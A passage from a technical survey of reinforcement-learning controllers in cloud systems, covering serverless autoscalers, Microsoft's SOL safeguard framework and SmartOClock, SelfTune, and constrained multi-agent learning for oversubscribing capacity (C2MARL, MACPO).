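The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that reactions to a disturbance die down. When something disturbs the population, the best policy changes in response, and agents that follow it change the population again. This second change must be smaller than the original disturbance. The proof assumes this condition, so an operator still needs to find out whether it holds on a particular platform. The theorem also requires that small changes in the population have only small effects, and that the agents encounter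 every situation that matters to a good policy.

For the test, Mao and colleagues ran 50 serverless functions on 22 virtual machines. Because real functions are not identical, the researchers allowed several types of agent. The neural-network version had 15 to 30 percent lower tail latency than ENSURE and used 29 percent fewer containers. But the theorem covers only a simpler version that uses linear functions instead of neural networks. That version also beat ENSURE but earned less reward than the neural-network version.

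### Adapting to new workloads

A function's workload can change, and so can its neighbours. AWARE, the learning autoscaler for Kubernetes described earlier, addresses changing workloads and the problems of early training. Its agent comes from FIRM, a 2020 system that finds which part of an application is causing delays and uses reinforcement learning to give that part more resources. Qiu and colleagues built three mechanisms around this agent.

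The agent first trains offline on records of decisions made by Kubernetes' ordinary rules, which run the service in the meantime. It takes over when the average reward reaches a set threshold. Starting offline cut missed objectives during training by a factor of 16.9 compared with an agent that learned by trial and error from the start. However, reaching the threshold is poor evidence that the learned policy is ready, because the reward measured during the offline stage results from the rules' decisions, not the agent's. When the researchers set the threshold above what the rules could achieve, the agent never took over.

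Once the agent performs well, its policy stays fixed until low or erratic rewards trigger retraining. In tests with changing file sizes and loads, the average reward stayed within 3.6 percent of that of a fully trained agent, and the service missed its objectives about a third as often as with an agent that never retrained. A stricter trigger kept the agent retraining constantly, so the trigger needs to be set carefully. Operators of critical services can hand control back to the rules during retraining.

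When a workload is new to the agent, a second network condenses 20 of the agent's most successful episodes into a short numerical description, which the agent receives as an extra input. Similar workloads get similar descriptions, so the agent can reuse what it learned on one for another. With this method, the agent adapted 5.5 times faster than with the previous one, which copied a trained network and continued training it.

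Qiu and colleagues tested this on an 11-machine cluster with 1,000 artificial applications, although the paper's title refers to "production cloud systems". They assembled the applications from 16 building blocks, trained on 800 and tested on the other 200. The test workloads were therefore new combinations of familiar parts. The researchers acknowledge that a truly unfamiliar workload would still require training.

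AWARE and SIMPPO solve different problems, and combining them might cause a chain reaction of retraining. When one agent on a shared platform starts retraining, it disturbs its neighbours, whose rewards may then fall far enough to start their own retraining. The published AWARE experiments do not test for this.

### From a simulator to real machines

Training in a simulator would spare customers the early mistakes, but Qiu and colleagues avoided it because policies trained that way often transfer badly. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later measured how badly in *SAIR*. They built their own versions of FIRM and AWARE and trained both in a simulator that treated each stage of an application as a simple queue. Both improved there, with the share of missed targets on a text-generation application falling from about 40 percent to 21 percent. They then froze the policies and ran them on real machines.

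Leaving the starting allocation unchanged was safer than following the policy AWARE had learned in the simulator. FIRM's policy never changed the allocation, and tail latency peaked at 187 milliseconds during bursts, under the limit of 200. AWARE's policy did nothing under steady load and acted only occasionally during the same bursts, when tail latency reached 556 milliseconds.

This is a fair test of the simulator but not of AWARE as designed, because a frozen policy cannot retrain, and retraining is one of AWARE's main features. Su and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm from the original, trained each policy from a single random seed, and tested it in two-minute runs, which allow about a dozen decisions each. They were also promoting a rival system, although they say FIRM or AWARE would outperform it where plenty of past data is available.

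SAIR, a competing system, needs no prior training. A language model reads a record of past situations, actions and rewards, and proposes the next change. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the system learns by adding to the record. A fixed check reduces any proposed change that is too large, for example by allowing at most two extra copies at a time. Starting with no record, SAIR matched a version with a prepared record within three decisions, or about a minute. Su and colleagues also ran up to 16 controllers at once, but only to test whether decisions slowed down. The controllers recorded their decisions without carrying them out, so they could not interfere with one another.

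### How close any of this is to production

Newer designs still give each service its own agent. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based In-place Scaling Engine for Edge-cloud Systems* (Prodanov, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) uses a recent Kubernetes feature that resizes a container without restarting it. Its agents can therefore act every second, while Kubernetes' own autoscalers act every 15 seconds or about once a minute. The paper reports faster responses than a rule-based method and smooth adjustment when services come and go. Acting faster does not always help when several agents are learning, because each agent also changes its neighbours' conditions every second.

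Their evidence comes from experiments, as does the evidence for SIMPPO, the mean-field method, AWARE and SAIR. None of these papers reports a trial on paying customers' services. In *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning*, a dissertation that brings together FIRM, SIMPPO and AWARE, Qiu (2024) acknowledges that machine learning "still falls short" in production clouds.

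Google's Autopilot did reach production, but its learning is much more limited. According to Qiu and colleagues, it uses each job's history to pick whichever of several hand-designed formulas would have worked best. The learner can therefore choose a poor formula but cannot create a new one.

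## Learning agents on Azure servers with a safeguard around each

An agent with more freedom than Google's Autopilot needs checks around it. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework that makes developers write those checks. SOL stands for Safe On-node Learning, where a node is a single server. Its designers, from Microsoft Research, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin, wanted agents that could learn on the server they manage, next to customers' software.

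### What already runs on an Azure server

Each server in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, runs small management programs beside the virtual machines, which are the simulated computers that customers rent. Microsoft calls these programs agents, although in 2022 none of them learned on the server. Wang and colleagues counted 77:

| Class | Number | Typical job | Could learning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
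| Configuration | 25 | Updating the operating system | No |
| Services | 23 | Creating virtual machines | No |
| Monitoring | 18 | Recording how busy the server is | Yes |
| Watchdogs | 7 | Looking for hardware errors and intrusions | Yes |
| Resource control | 2 | Limiting power, managing memory | Yes |
| Access | 2 | Letting staff in to fix a fault | No |

The classes that could benefit contain 27 agents, or 35 percent, though this figure is a judgement about whole classes. Nearly all of these agents record measurements or look for faults, and only two of them control resources. The three agents that Wang and colleagues built all control resources, where a bad decision directly affects customers.

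These agents have to learn on the server because a central service would be too slow. One of the three predicts how many processor cores a customer will need in the next 25 milliseconds. Another checks which parts of memory are in use, which can produce 100 megabytes of data a minute for one virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, too much to send elsewhere.

Because the agent learns on the server, nobody can vet its model beforehand. Engineers can test the learning algorithm, but the model it produces depends on what the customer runs, and the provider cannot see inside a customer's virtual machine. Each server ends up with its own model, which may change within a minute. The agent also runs at low priority under a tight limit, such as 1 percent of the processor, so a busy server may delay it just when conditions are changing fastest.

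### Two loops

SOL splits each agent into a model, which learns and predicts, and an actuator, which changes the server's settings. The two run in separate loops, so the actuator can still act when the model is stuck.

1. The model loop collects measurements and checks that each one is plausible. It discards those that fail.
2. Once it has enough valid data, it updates the model and makes a prediction with an expiry time. If too little valid data arrives before a deadline, SOL sends the actuator a default prediction, which comes from a simple, cautious rule. Defaults also expire, because they too depend on recent measurements.
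3. At set intervals, SOL assesses the model's accuracy. While the model is failing, SOL withholds its predictions and sends defaults. The model keeps learning in the meantime and can win back control.
4. The actuator acts as soon as a prediction arrives. If it has no fresh prediction after a maximum wait, it takes a safe action.
5. A separate check measures how the server or its customers are doing, whatever the model predicts. If the result is bad, SOL runs a mitigation function and halts the actuator until the problem passes.

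Developers must also supply a clean-up function that stops the agent and restores the server's normal settings. Staff can call it at any time and more than once, even if the agent has crashed. They don't need to know how the agent works, which matters because different teams write the agents, and the engineer dealing with a fault may never have seen the one responsible. Agents can make decisions every 25 milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve them, so human oversight in SOL mostly means being able to remove the agent.

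SOL requires these checks to exist but cannot ensure that they are useful. For example, a performance check that always reported success would satisfy the interface. When Wang and colleagues rewrote an existing agent with the full set of safeguards, it grew only from 1,900 lines of code to 1,990. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure and where to set the thresholds.

### One agent second by second

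Overclocking runs a processor faster than its normal frequency, which uses more power and wears it out sooner. The agent SmartOverclock tries to overclock only when the customer's software benefits. In the tests, the normal frequency was 1.5 gigahertz and the agent could raise it to 1.9 or 2.3. The processor supports up to 2.6, so the tests imitated overclocking within its limits.

The agent cannot measure response times inside the virtual machine, so it uses the number of instructions the processor completes per second as a proxy. If a higher frequency raises this number, the agent treats the increase as a benefit to the customer.

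SmartOverclock uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in state s. In its standard form, the method corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, γ discounts later rewards, and η sets the size of the correction. SmartOverclock makes this correction every second, then picks the frequency with the highest estimate 90 percent of the time and a random one 10 percent of the time. Without the random choices, an agent that had settled on the normal frequency would never detect that the workload now needed more speed.

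Suppose the virtual machine finishes a long calculation and starts waiting for its disk. A higher frequency no longer helps, but the estimates still favour it. The agent compares the reward it gets while overclocking with the reward it would expect at the normal frequency. If the average difference over the last ten seconds falls below a threshold, SOL overrides the model and sets the normal frequency, except during the random trials, which continue. If the model stalls, the actuator waits up to five seconds for a prediction and then returns to the normal frequency.

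The end-to-end check uses the share of processor cycles that do work:

α = (cycles when the processor is awake − cycles when it is stalled) / all cycles

The check disables overclocking when the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds is too low, meaning that at least nine in ten readings were below the threshold. After a busy spell, the processor must be idle for about 90 seconds before the check reacts, while about ten seconds of renewed activity switches overclocking back on. The delay is acceptable when the only harm is wasted electricity, but it is too long to prevent a circuit breaker from tripping.

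When the work alternated between computing and idling, running constantly at 2.3 gigahertz gave 13 percent more performance than SmartOverclock but used twice the power.

### Breaking the agents on purpose

The other two agents can harm customers more directly. SmartHarvest lends a customer's idle cores to a low-priority virtual machine and must return them before the customer needs them. SmartHarvest predates SOL, and the doctoral thesis *Improving cloud efficiency with online learning* (Wang, 2022) presents SOL as a way to make it easier to build more such agents. SmartMemory moves rarely used data to slower, cheaper memory and aims to serve at least 80 percent of memory accesses from fast memory.

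Wang and colleagues injected faults into each agent and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguard:

| Agent | Fault | Measure | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings impossible | Lost performance | 17% | None |
| SmartOverclock | Model always picks top speed | Extra power | 268% | 18% |
| SmartOverclock | Model stalls for 30 seconds | Extra power | 36% | 3% |
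| SmartHarvest | Misleading data from full use | Added tail latency | Up to 40% | Well under 10% |
| SmartHarvest | Model stalls for 1 second | Added tail latency | Up to 30% | Reduced by up to a factor of 3 |
| SmartMemory | Workload that is hard to learn | Time on target | 66% | 90% |

The 268 percent comes from software that mostly waits for its disk, so all the extra processor speed was wasted. The same broken model did no harm to a storage service that always benefits from a faster processor. The safeguard could not remove the last 18 percent, and some waste is unavoidable when a check needs several bad seconds before it can act.

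SmartHarvest can collect misleading data that reinforces its own mistakes. Suppose it lends out two of a customer's eight cores, and the customer then uses all six that remain. The agent cannot tell whether the customer needed six cores or eight. If it records six, it will learn to lend the two cores again. The safeguard therefore discards all data from periods when the customer uses every available core. When Wang and colleagues broke SmartHarvest's model outright, the accuracy check reduced the harm to customers by up to a factor of four, but SmartHarvest lent fewer cores.

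The SmartMemory test alternated 150 seconds of work with 80 seconds of sleep, so the memory that mattered kept changing. On its own, the end-to-end check corrected isolated breaches at once by moving the 100 busiest regions back to fast memory, but correction took minutes when the model stayed inaccurate for several rounds. Adding the accuracy check prevented that longer breach, because the agent fell back on a default that keeps 95 percent of the active regions in fast memory. Even with every safeguard working, the agent missed its target a tenth of the time. SOL makes breaches shorter and rarer, so it suits a target that tolerates some of them.

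Each test also used a fault that the safeguard was designed to catch. The bad readings for SmartOverclock were outside the possible range, which the range check detects. A counter that read 20 percent too high would usually pass that check. Wang and colleagues warn that the workload, the model and the server may all cause problems at the same time, but their tests inject only one kind of fault at a time.

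### Harm that a proxy misses

Wang and colleagues concede that instructions per second is an imperfect proxy, but say it works for most optimised software. A program that repeatedly checks whether another has finished completes many instructions but does no useful work. SmartOverclock would still measure a benefit from running it faster. Its accuracy check relies on the same count, and α would also be high, so no safeguard would trigger.

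Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues (2024) give evidence of the problem from real services in *SmartOClock*, which describes a later Microsoft system. They argue that a platform that relies on processor measurements may overclock at the wrong times. In their tests, some services met their response-time targets with busy processors, while others missed them at low usage. They also ran a conferencing service on two virtual machines, one busy and one quiet. The operator wanted average usage below 50 percent. The pair already met that target, so speeding up the busy machine had no value, but an agent that measures only that machine cannot detect this. SmartOClock therefore lets customers specify when their software needs more speed, and they can use response times to do so. This replaces the proxy with the real target, but it depends on customers to supply the information.

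SmartOverclock's checks also do not cover processor wear. Stojkovic and colleagues estimate that overclocking a processor half the time would use up five years of its life in less than a year. Returning to the normal frequency stops the waste of power, but neither that nor the clean-up function undoes the wear. The worst case is a service that always benefits from speed, because the continued benefit leads SmartOverclock to keep overclocking. SmartOClock gives each processor a weekly allowance of overclocking time and refuses further requests once that time runs out.

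### Several learners on one server

*SOL* reports no test with several learning agents running on the same server. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on one machine because they considered the agents on each node independent of each other, and they evaluated the three agents separately. All three could plausibly manage the same virtual machine, and the twelve learners on a serverless platform had slowed one another badly.

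Suppose SmartMemory moves some of a customer's data to slow memory. The processor then spends more time waiting, so α falls and SmartOverclock's safeguard returns the processor to its normal speed, as designed. The customer has now lost both fast memory and processor speed. At the lower speed, the customer's work takes longer and may need more cores at once, which would make SmartHarvest's recent predictions too low. Neighbouring learners therefore have to adapt to a safeguard's interventions as well as to other changes.

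In a related criticism, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* that SOL cannot express properties that several learned agents may affect, such as fair access to the processor, because it ties each check to one agent. They also object that SOL leaves developers with too much work. They propose that engineers instead declare a property of the whole system, for example that no task ready to run should wait more than 100 milliseconds. Software then turns the declaration into a monitor inside the operating system. If the system violates the property, the monitor can log the event, restore the old policy, start retraining, or lower the priority of some tasks.

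This would detect the customer's double slowdown, which SOL might miss. It would not necessarily show which agent to replace, since each may be behaving reasonably given what the others do. An operator could switch off all the learners on the server, which is safe but gives up their benefits. Saxena and colleagues also warn that a malicious program might trigger retraining repeatedly.

### Sharing a rack's power

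Agents on different servers can also affect one another through their power use. Each rack of servers has a power limit, and if the rack exceeds it, a separate mechanism slows the rack's processors (power capping). One server's overclocking can therefore slow down its neighbours, and SmartOverclock cannot detect this.

SmartOClock divides the rack's power among its servers according to need. In one example, two servers share 1,300 watts and normally draw 400 and 300, which leaves 600 spare. The first server usually needs 50 watts for overclocking and the second needs 100, so they receive 200 and 400 of the spare watts, for total budgets of 600 and 700. Each server then makes its own decisions within its budget and can continue if the central controller fails.

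The budgets are based on forecasts, so some servers will have power they don't need while others run short. A server that runs short may exceed its budget by a small step, such as 20 watts, and wait about 30 seconds. If the rack sends no warning, the server tries another step. The rack sends the warning at around 95 percent of its power limit, and every server exceeding its budget then steps back.

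Stojkovic and colleagues simulated this using six weeks of records from Microsoft's servers. For the racks with the highest power use, they compared it with an ideal controller that always knows the rack's exact power draw:

| Method | Capping events (ideal = 1) | Overclocking requests met |
|---|---|---|
| Grant every request | 118.6 | 55% |
| Fixed budget for each server | 5.5 | 72% |
| Explore beyond budgets, no warnings | 27.4 | 81% |
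| Explore with warnings (SmartOClock) | 6.3 | 89% |
| Ideal controller | 1 | 92% |

Granting every request for extra speed doesn't work, because capping then takes that speed away. Fixed budgets are the safest practical option but waste power. With one shared warning, the servers can use most of the power that fixed budgets waste, without causing many more capping events. The agents still cross the warning level and sometimes the limit, so the actual safeguard is still the capping mechanism, which does not depend on their predictions.

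This is good evidence for a shared warning signal but weaker evidence about learning agents. SmartOClock's servers forecast power from the previous week's typical day and search in fixed steps, which is much simpler than reinforcement learning. The full system has run on 36 servers in an experiment. Microsoft also built a 56-server cluster for production services, but its servers did not yet coordinate across the cluster, and the engineers gave it enough power to avoid capping. Soni (2024) adds that when power is scarce, the rule for sharing it across the group must not leave some workloads permanently without any.

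### What Microsoft has put into production

Microsoft has used online learning on a large scale, but with a learner that controls much less than SOL allows. *SelfTune* (Karthikeyan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system on tens of thousands of machines that run background jobs for services such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email. A hand-written scheduler on each machine limits how many jobs may run at once. It raises the limit by one if the machine has plenty of spare capacity and halves it if any resource is overloaded. The learner controls only how often the scheduler makes this decision.

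Each machine has its own learner, which updates once a day. With a single parameter w, it tries either w + δ or w − δ at random, receives a reward r, and changes w by (η/δ) · r in the direction it tried. If the two settings would earn r₊ and r₋, the average change is

η · (r₊ − r₋) / (2δ)

so over time w moves towards the better setting. The learner needs no model of the machine and settles after about 20 updates. It never stops exploring, because the best setting changes with the workload.

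Karthikeyan and colleagues started with a few hundred servers and expanded gradually. They compared machines with and without the learner in the same cluster, because usage could change by up to 32 percent from week to week but differed by at most 2 percent between two halves of a cluster. In one comparison, the learner raised the number of completed background jobs by up to 17 percent, and the gain disappeared when they switched it off. The largest improvement was in a cluster with an outdated setting of 20 minutes, where the typical machine settled at six minutes and the share of jobs the scheduler accepted rose by 178 percent.

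The one parameter still affects safety, because it determines how quickly the scheduler responds to an overload. In another cluster, the typical machine settled at about ten minutes, up from a default of six seconds, while the reward counted only accepted background jobs. A machine might then stay overloaded for ten minutes before the scheduler cut back, which could slow down email for users. Karthikeyan and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the share of time resources stayed within their healthy range. This is reassuring on average but does not rule out occasional long overloads.

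The machines also have little chance to interfere with one another, since each runs jobs on its own stored data. SelfTune therefore shows that many learners can work safely side by side when they barely interact, an easier problem than three agents sharing one virtual machine. A successor, *OPPerTune* (2024), adjusts numerical settings and choices between options together, and Microsoft has deployed it on two business applications in Azure. In experiments, it cut the response time of the slowest 5 percent of requests by more than half compared with settings that experts had chosen before deployment.

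## Overselling cloud capacity with limits built into training

SOL's safeguards check a learned policy from outside and override it when something goes wrong. Designers can also build a limit into training, so that the agents learn policies that respect it. Overselling cloud capacity is a hard test of this approach, because the agents' decisions affect the same machines and the provider earns more the closer it gets to the limit.

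### Selling more cores than there are

Customers usually request enough capacity for their busiest hour and use much less the rest of the time. On Alibaba's cloud, customers used less than half of what they had requested most of the time. Because customers rarely need all their capacity at once, a provider can oversubscribe, which means selling more capacity than it has. When a customer requests ten processor cores, the provider might set aside only four. The customer's virtual machine can still use all ten as long as the physical machine has cores to spare.

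A physical machine may crash if too many of its customers are busy at once. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Cooperative Oversubscription for Cloud by Chance-Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a machine "hot" when more than 60 percent of its processor capacity is in use. Their method, C2MARL, is designed to save as many cores as possible while keeping hot machines rare. At the time, cloud providers oversold only to their own internal users.

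C2MARL has one agent for each subscriber, a customer who may run many virtual machines. When a subscriber requests new machines, its agent decides whether to set aside 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 or 100 percent of the requested cores. The agents' inputs include the state of the cluster, the current requests and the hour of the day. An ordinary scheduler then places the virtual machines, and all agents receive the same reward, based on the number of cores saved.

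Providers usually oversell capacity by the same fixed percentage for every subscriber. Agents can do better by using differences in when subscribers need capacity. Suppose one subscriber needs eight cores in the morning and two at night, and another needs two in the morning and eight at night. A provider that reserves each subscriber's peak needs 16 cores, but the two together never use more than ten.

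The limit applies to each machine k:

P(share of time that machine k is hot < δ) ≥ α

Sheng and colleagues set δ to 1/40, which is three hours in a five-day week, and tested α at 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The limit is probabilistic, so at α = 0.95 a machine may exceed its allowance of hot hours in one week out of twenty.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Constrained learning maximises the expected reward J(π) subject to an expected cost J_c(π) of at most d. A simpler method maximises J(π) − p · J_c(π) with a fixed penalty p. As with the autoscaler's reward, the agent will then break the limit whenever the reward gained exceeds the added penalty.

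Suppose a provider oversells by x percent, earns x dollars an hour from it, and has overloaded machines x²/400 percent of the time. It wants machines to be overloaded at most 1 percent of the time. With a penalty of 10 dollars per percentage point of overload, the agent maximises x − 10x²/400 and chooses x = 20, which gives exactly 1 percent. If the price of a core then doubles, the agent maximises 2x − 10x²/400 and chooses x = 40. Machines are then overloaded 4 percent of the time, although nobody has changed the penalty or the limit.

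The Lagrangian method makes the penalty adjustable. It replaces p with a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, and uses the function

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

Training searches for the policy that maximises L when λ is set to minimise it. Gu, Kuba and colleagues explain in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) why this enforces the limit. If a policy breaks the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows, so that policy cannot be the solution. For a policy within the limit, L is smallest when λ is zero, which leaves only the reward.

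In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

λ becomes max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d))

The penalty λ rises while the overload is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the example, λ starts at 10 and the overload is 4 percent. With η = 1, the first update raises λ to 13, which cuts the overload to 2.4 percent. After ten updates the overload is still 1.2 percent. It approaches 1 percent as λ approaches 20, the right penalty for the new price. The limit holds at the end, but λ rose to the right value only because the agent kept breaking the limit.

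*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) reports that most studies of learning in multi-agent systems use fixed penalties.

### Five hundred limits reduced to one

Sheng and colleagues simulated an internal cloud with 500 machines, so they started with 500 chance limits. They reduced these to one average limit in two steps.

First, they counted the whole cluster as hot whenever any machine was hot. If the cluster is hot for less than 1/40 of the time, so is every machine in it. This is stricter than necessary. If 40 machines are each hot for one hour, at different times, all of them are within their limits, but the cluster counts as hot for 40 hours.

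Second, they replaced the chance limit with an average. Let H be the share of time that the cluster is hot. Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

P(H ≥ δ) ≤ E[H] / δ

where E[H] is the expected value of H. If E[H] is at most (1 − α)δ, then the probability of reaching δ is at most 1 − α, as the chance limit requires. For α = 0.95 and δ = 1/40, the average must stay below 0.125 percent, or one hot hour in nearly seven working weeks. The problem now has the standard constrained form, and each agent trains on the reward

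r + λ · (d − C)

where r is the reward for saved cores, d is (1 − α)δ, and C is 1 if any machine is hot and 0 otherwise.

The agents learn with VDN, one of the two standard team methods that settled on worse joint actions when mismatches carried a penalty. C2MARL estimates the value of a joint action as a value for the cluster's state plus a separate value for each agent with a current request. Suppose that overselling to either of two subscribers is worth 1, but overselling to both overloads a machine and is worth −5. If each agent's choice adds 1, the sum predicts 2 for both, and no other pair of numbers fits all the cases. The agents can still learn to avoid the overload, but the method cannot represent exactly how their choices combine to cause it, even though it is the most important outcome to avoid.

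### Results in a simulator

The table shows how many of the requested cores each method saved. "Risk" is the highest probability that any one machine exceeded its allowance of hot hours. The moving-average method sets aside a subscriber's recent average use, and the predicted-peak method sets aside the most the subscriber is likely to use.

| Method | Internal cloud: cores saved | Internal cloud: risk | Azure: cores saved | Azure: risk |
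|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside 40% for everyone | 60% | 22.7% | 60% | 100% |
| Set aside 60% for everyone | 40% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Moving average | 49.2% | 0% | 8.2% | 0% |
| Predicted peak | 49.9% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 0% |
| C2MARL, α = 0.95 | 59.9% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0% |
| C2MARL, α = 0.75 | 66.1% | 9.8% | 15.3% | 19.0% |

On the internal cloud, C2MARL with the strictest limit saved as many cores as setting aside 40 percent for every subscriber, at less than a sixth of the risk. The agents did this by choosing whom to oversell to and when. In one case, they set aside only 20 percent for two subscribers whose use peaked at different times. In another, they set aside 60 percent for a subscriber whose use peaked above 80 percent, because its virtual machines ran for only two hours.

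Sheng and colleagues report an improvement of 20 to 86 percent over existing methods. The 86 percent comes from a comparison that favors C2MARL. On the Azure data with α = 0.75, C2MARL was allowed to break the limit in a quarter of weeks, while the methods it beat never broke it. With α = 0.95, the gain on Azure was 27 percent.

The researchers report no deployment. They considered online training on a real cloud intractable, so they built a simulator that replays logs from an internal cluster in February 2022 and from Azure in 2019. In the main experiment on the internal cloud, training took 1,800 episodes. If each episode covers a five-day week, as the allowance of three hot hours implies, the same training on a live cluster would take about 35 years.

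C2MARL can exceed its limit during training, because the agents sometimes choose percentages at random and the multiplier grows only when machines overheat too often. Once training stops, nothing adjusts the multiplier, so the policy respects the limit only while customers behave much as they did in the logs. For the tests, the researchers drew each subscriber's usage at each hour from a bell curve fitted to the data. If they drew these values independently, the tests would rarely include an event that makes many customers busy at once, such as a holiday sale, when overselling is most dangerous.

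### Agents that update in turn

Gu and colleagues tried to keep agents within their limits throughout training. In their setting, all agents share one reward, but each has its own safety limits. Changes by two agents may each be safe alone but break a limit together. Their method, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), therefore updates the agents one at a time in random order, and each agent allows for the changes already made. Each must also stay within a trust region, the set of policies close enough to its current one for estimates to be reliable.

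MACPO measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ. Gu and colleagues prove that, for each agent,

new cost ≤ old cost + E + ν · (D₁ + … + D_n)

Here E is the estimated effect of the agent's own change on its cost, and D₁ to D_n are the largest divergences between each agent's old and new policies in any state. The factor ν is 4γA/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts later costs and A is the most that one action can alter the expected cost. If the right-hand side stays within every agent's limit, no update can break a limit. Each agent's update uses some of the remaining room, leaving less for the agents after it.

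The resulting theorem guarantees that if the first joint policy keeps within all limits, every later one does too, and the expected reward never falls. But the agents must know exactly how each action affects future rewards and costs, and they can change only very slowly. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. If the cost is one unit below the limit and E is zero, the divergences can total at most 0.000025. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could then raise the probability of one of them from 50 percent to about 50.4 percent, provided no other agent changes. If one agent is exactly at its limit, the others cannot change at all until it has lowered its cost.

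The algorithm that Gu and colleagues actually ran makes several approximations:

- Neural networks estimate the future rewards and costs.
- The trust region limits the average divergence over sampled states, not the largest divergence in any state.
- Straight-line approximations replace the true effects of a change on reward and cost.
- If an update breaks a limit anyway, the agent takes a recovery step that only lowers its cost.

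*SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that with these approximations, the guarantee no longer covers each run. The recovery step also handles only one limit per agent. Du and colleagues extend it to several by giving the most weight to the limits the agent has exceeded furthest.

MACPO also requires a lot of computation, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Gu and colleagues therefore offer MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses multipliers and needs less computation. At every update, it resets each multiplier to zero and then adjusts it in a few steps (five in the experiments). Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too few steps early in training.

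They tested both methods on simulated robots whose joints belonged to different agents. In one task, a four-legged robot ran down a corridor and incurred a cost of 1 whenever it fell over or came within 1.8 metres of a wall. Both methods started with unsafe policies, so the theorem did not apply, but they soon brought the cost close to zero. Three ordinary multi-agent methods kept breaking the limits. One of them, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the safe methods on every task.

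A later comparison was less favourable. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) tested both methods with Gu and colleagues' tuned settings, but with limits on the robots' speed and posture. MACPO did worst of the safe methods and could not learn to avoid violations even on the simplest robot. Li and Azizan were promoting their own method, and some of their tasks differed from the original ones, but the result suggests that MACPO's practical version can fall well short of what its theorem guarantees.

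### What an average allows

Even an exact version of MACPO would limit only the expected cost. Suppose the limit allows a machine to be overloaded in an average of 1 percent of the 10,000 one-minute intervals in an episode (about a week). A policy could comply while overloading the machine for 100 minutes in a row every week, or while avoiding overload for 99 weeks and then overloading the machine for the whole of the hundredth.

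Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, an overload 500 intervals from now counts less than 1 percent as much as one now, so a policy can meet the limit by postponing overloads.

Limits on single machines also allow frequent overloads across a cluster. If ten independent machines are each overloaded 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one is overloaded is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. With 500 machines it is over 99 percent. C2MARL avoids this by limiting how often at least one machine in the cluster is overloaded. Real machines are not independent, because demand often rises everywhere at once. Overloads then happen less often but affect many machines together, which leaves nowhere to move the work.

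| Kind of limit | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Overloaded at most 1% of the time on average | 100 overloaded minutes in a row each week |
| Chance | Within the weekly allowance with 95% probability | Exceeding the allowance in one week out of twenty |
| All-time | Never overloaded | No overload |

### Limits that hold at every moment

Li and Azizan object that limits on averages don't guarantee safety at any particular moment, which is unacceptable when one violation could be catastrophic. They add that a system can be within its limit and already certain to break it. Suppose a machine is 55 percent busy, its limit is 60 percent, and its load is rising by five points a minute. It will pass the limit after one minute, so if moving a virtual machine elsewhere takes three, the agents cannot prevent the violation. Most methods still train agents to earn reward in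 such a state, which makes no sense.

Their remedy begins with a function h(x), which is zero or more when state x is within the limit. They then define the safety value of a state as the worst discounted value of h that the system will ever reach from there. It satisfies

V(x) = γ · min(h(x), V(x′))

where x′ is the next state. If V(x) is zero or more, the agents can stay within the limit forever. The states where this holds form a safe region.

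Each agent has two policies. Its safety policy aims to maximize V, regardless of reward. Its task policy aims to maximize reward, but inside the safe region it may choose only actions after which the safety policies could still keep the system safe. Outside the region, it copies the safety policy. The agents again update one at a time, so with five agents and ten actions each, every round of updates compares 50 options per state instead of 100,000 joint actions.

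Li and Azizan prove that this process converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy without breaking the shared limit. This is weaker than finding the best joint policy, for the same reason that players in the climbing game got stuck at a payoff of 7. The safe region may be smaller than the largest possible one, and its size depends on the agents' starting policies and the order in which they update. If it is smaller, the agents give up reward in states that better coordination would have made safe.

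The version for complex systems also gives up the strict guarantee. It uses additional neural networks to estimate the safety values and enforces the limit with a multiplier. On six robot tasks, it earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and broke the limits no more often by the end of training. On the two simpler robots, it earned less than methods with no limits. It also broke the limits heavily at first, because the agents learned to run fast before they learned to stay under the speed limit. MACPO had fewer early violations in those tests because its agents took longer to learn to run fast.

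An all-time limit would also defeat the purpose of overselling. When outcomes are random, a state is safe under Li and Azizan's definition only if no possible sequence of events breaks the limit. All of a provider's customers could use everything they requested at once, however unlikely that is. A provider that cannot restrict them or move their work in time can meet the definition only by not overselling. Sheng and colleagues chose a chance limit for this reason. Providers that oversell must therefore accept some overloads and need a way to cope with them.

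### Dividing limits between agents

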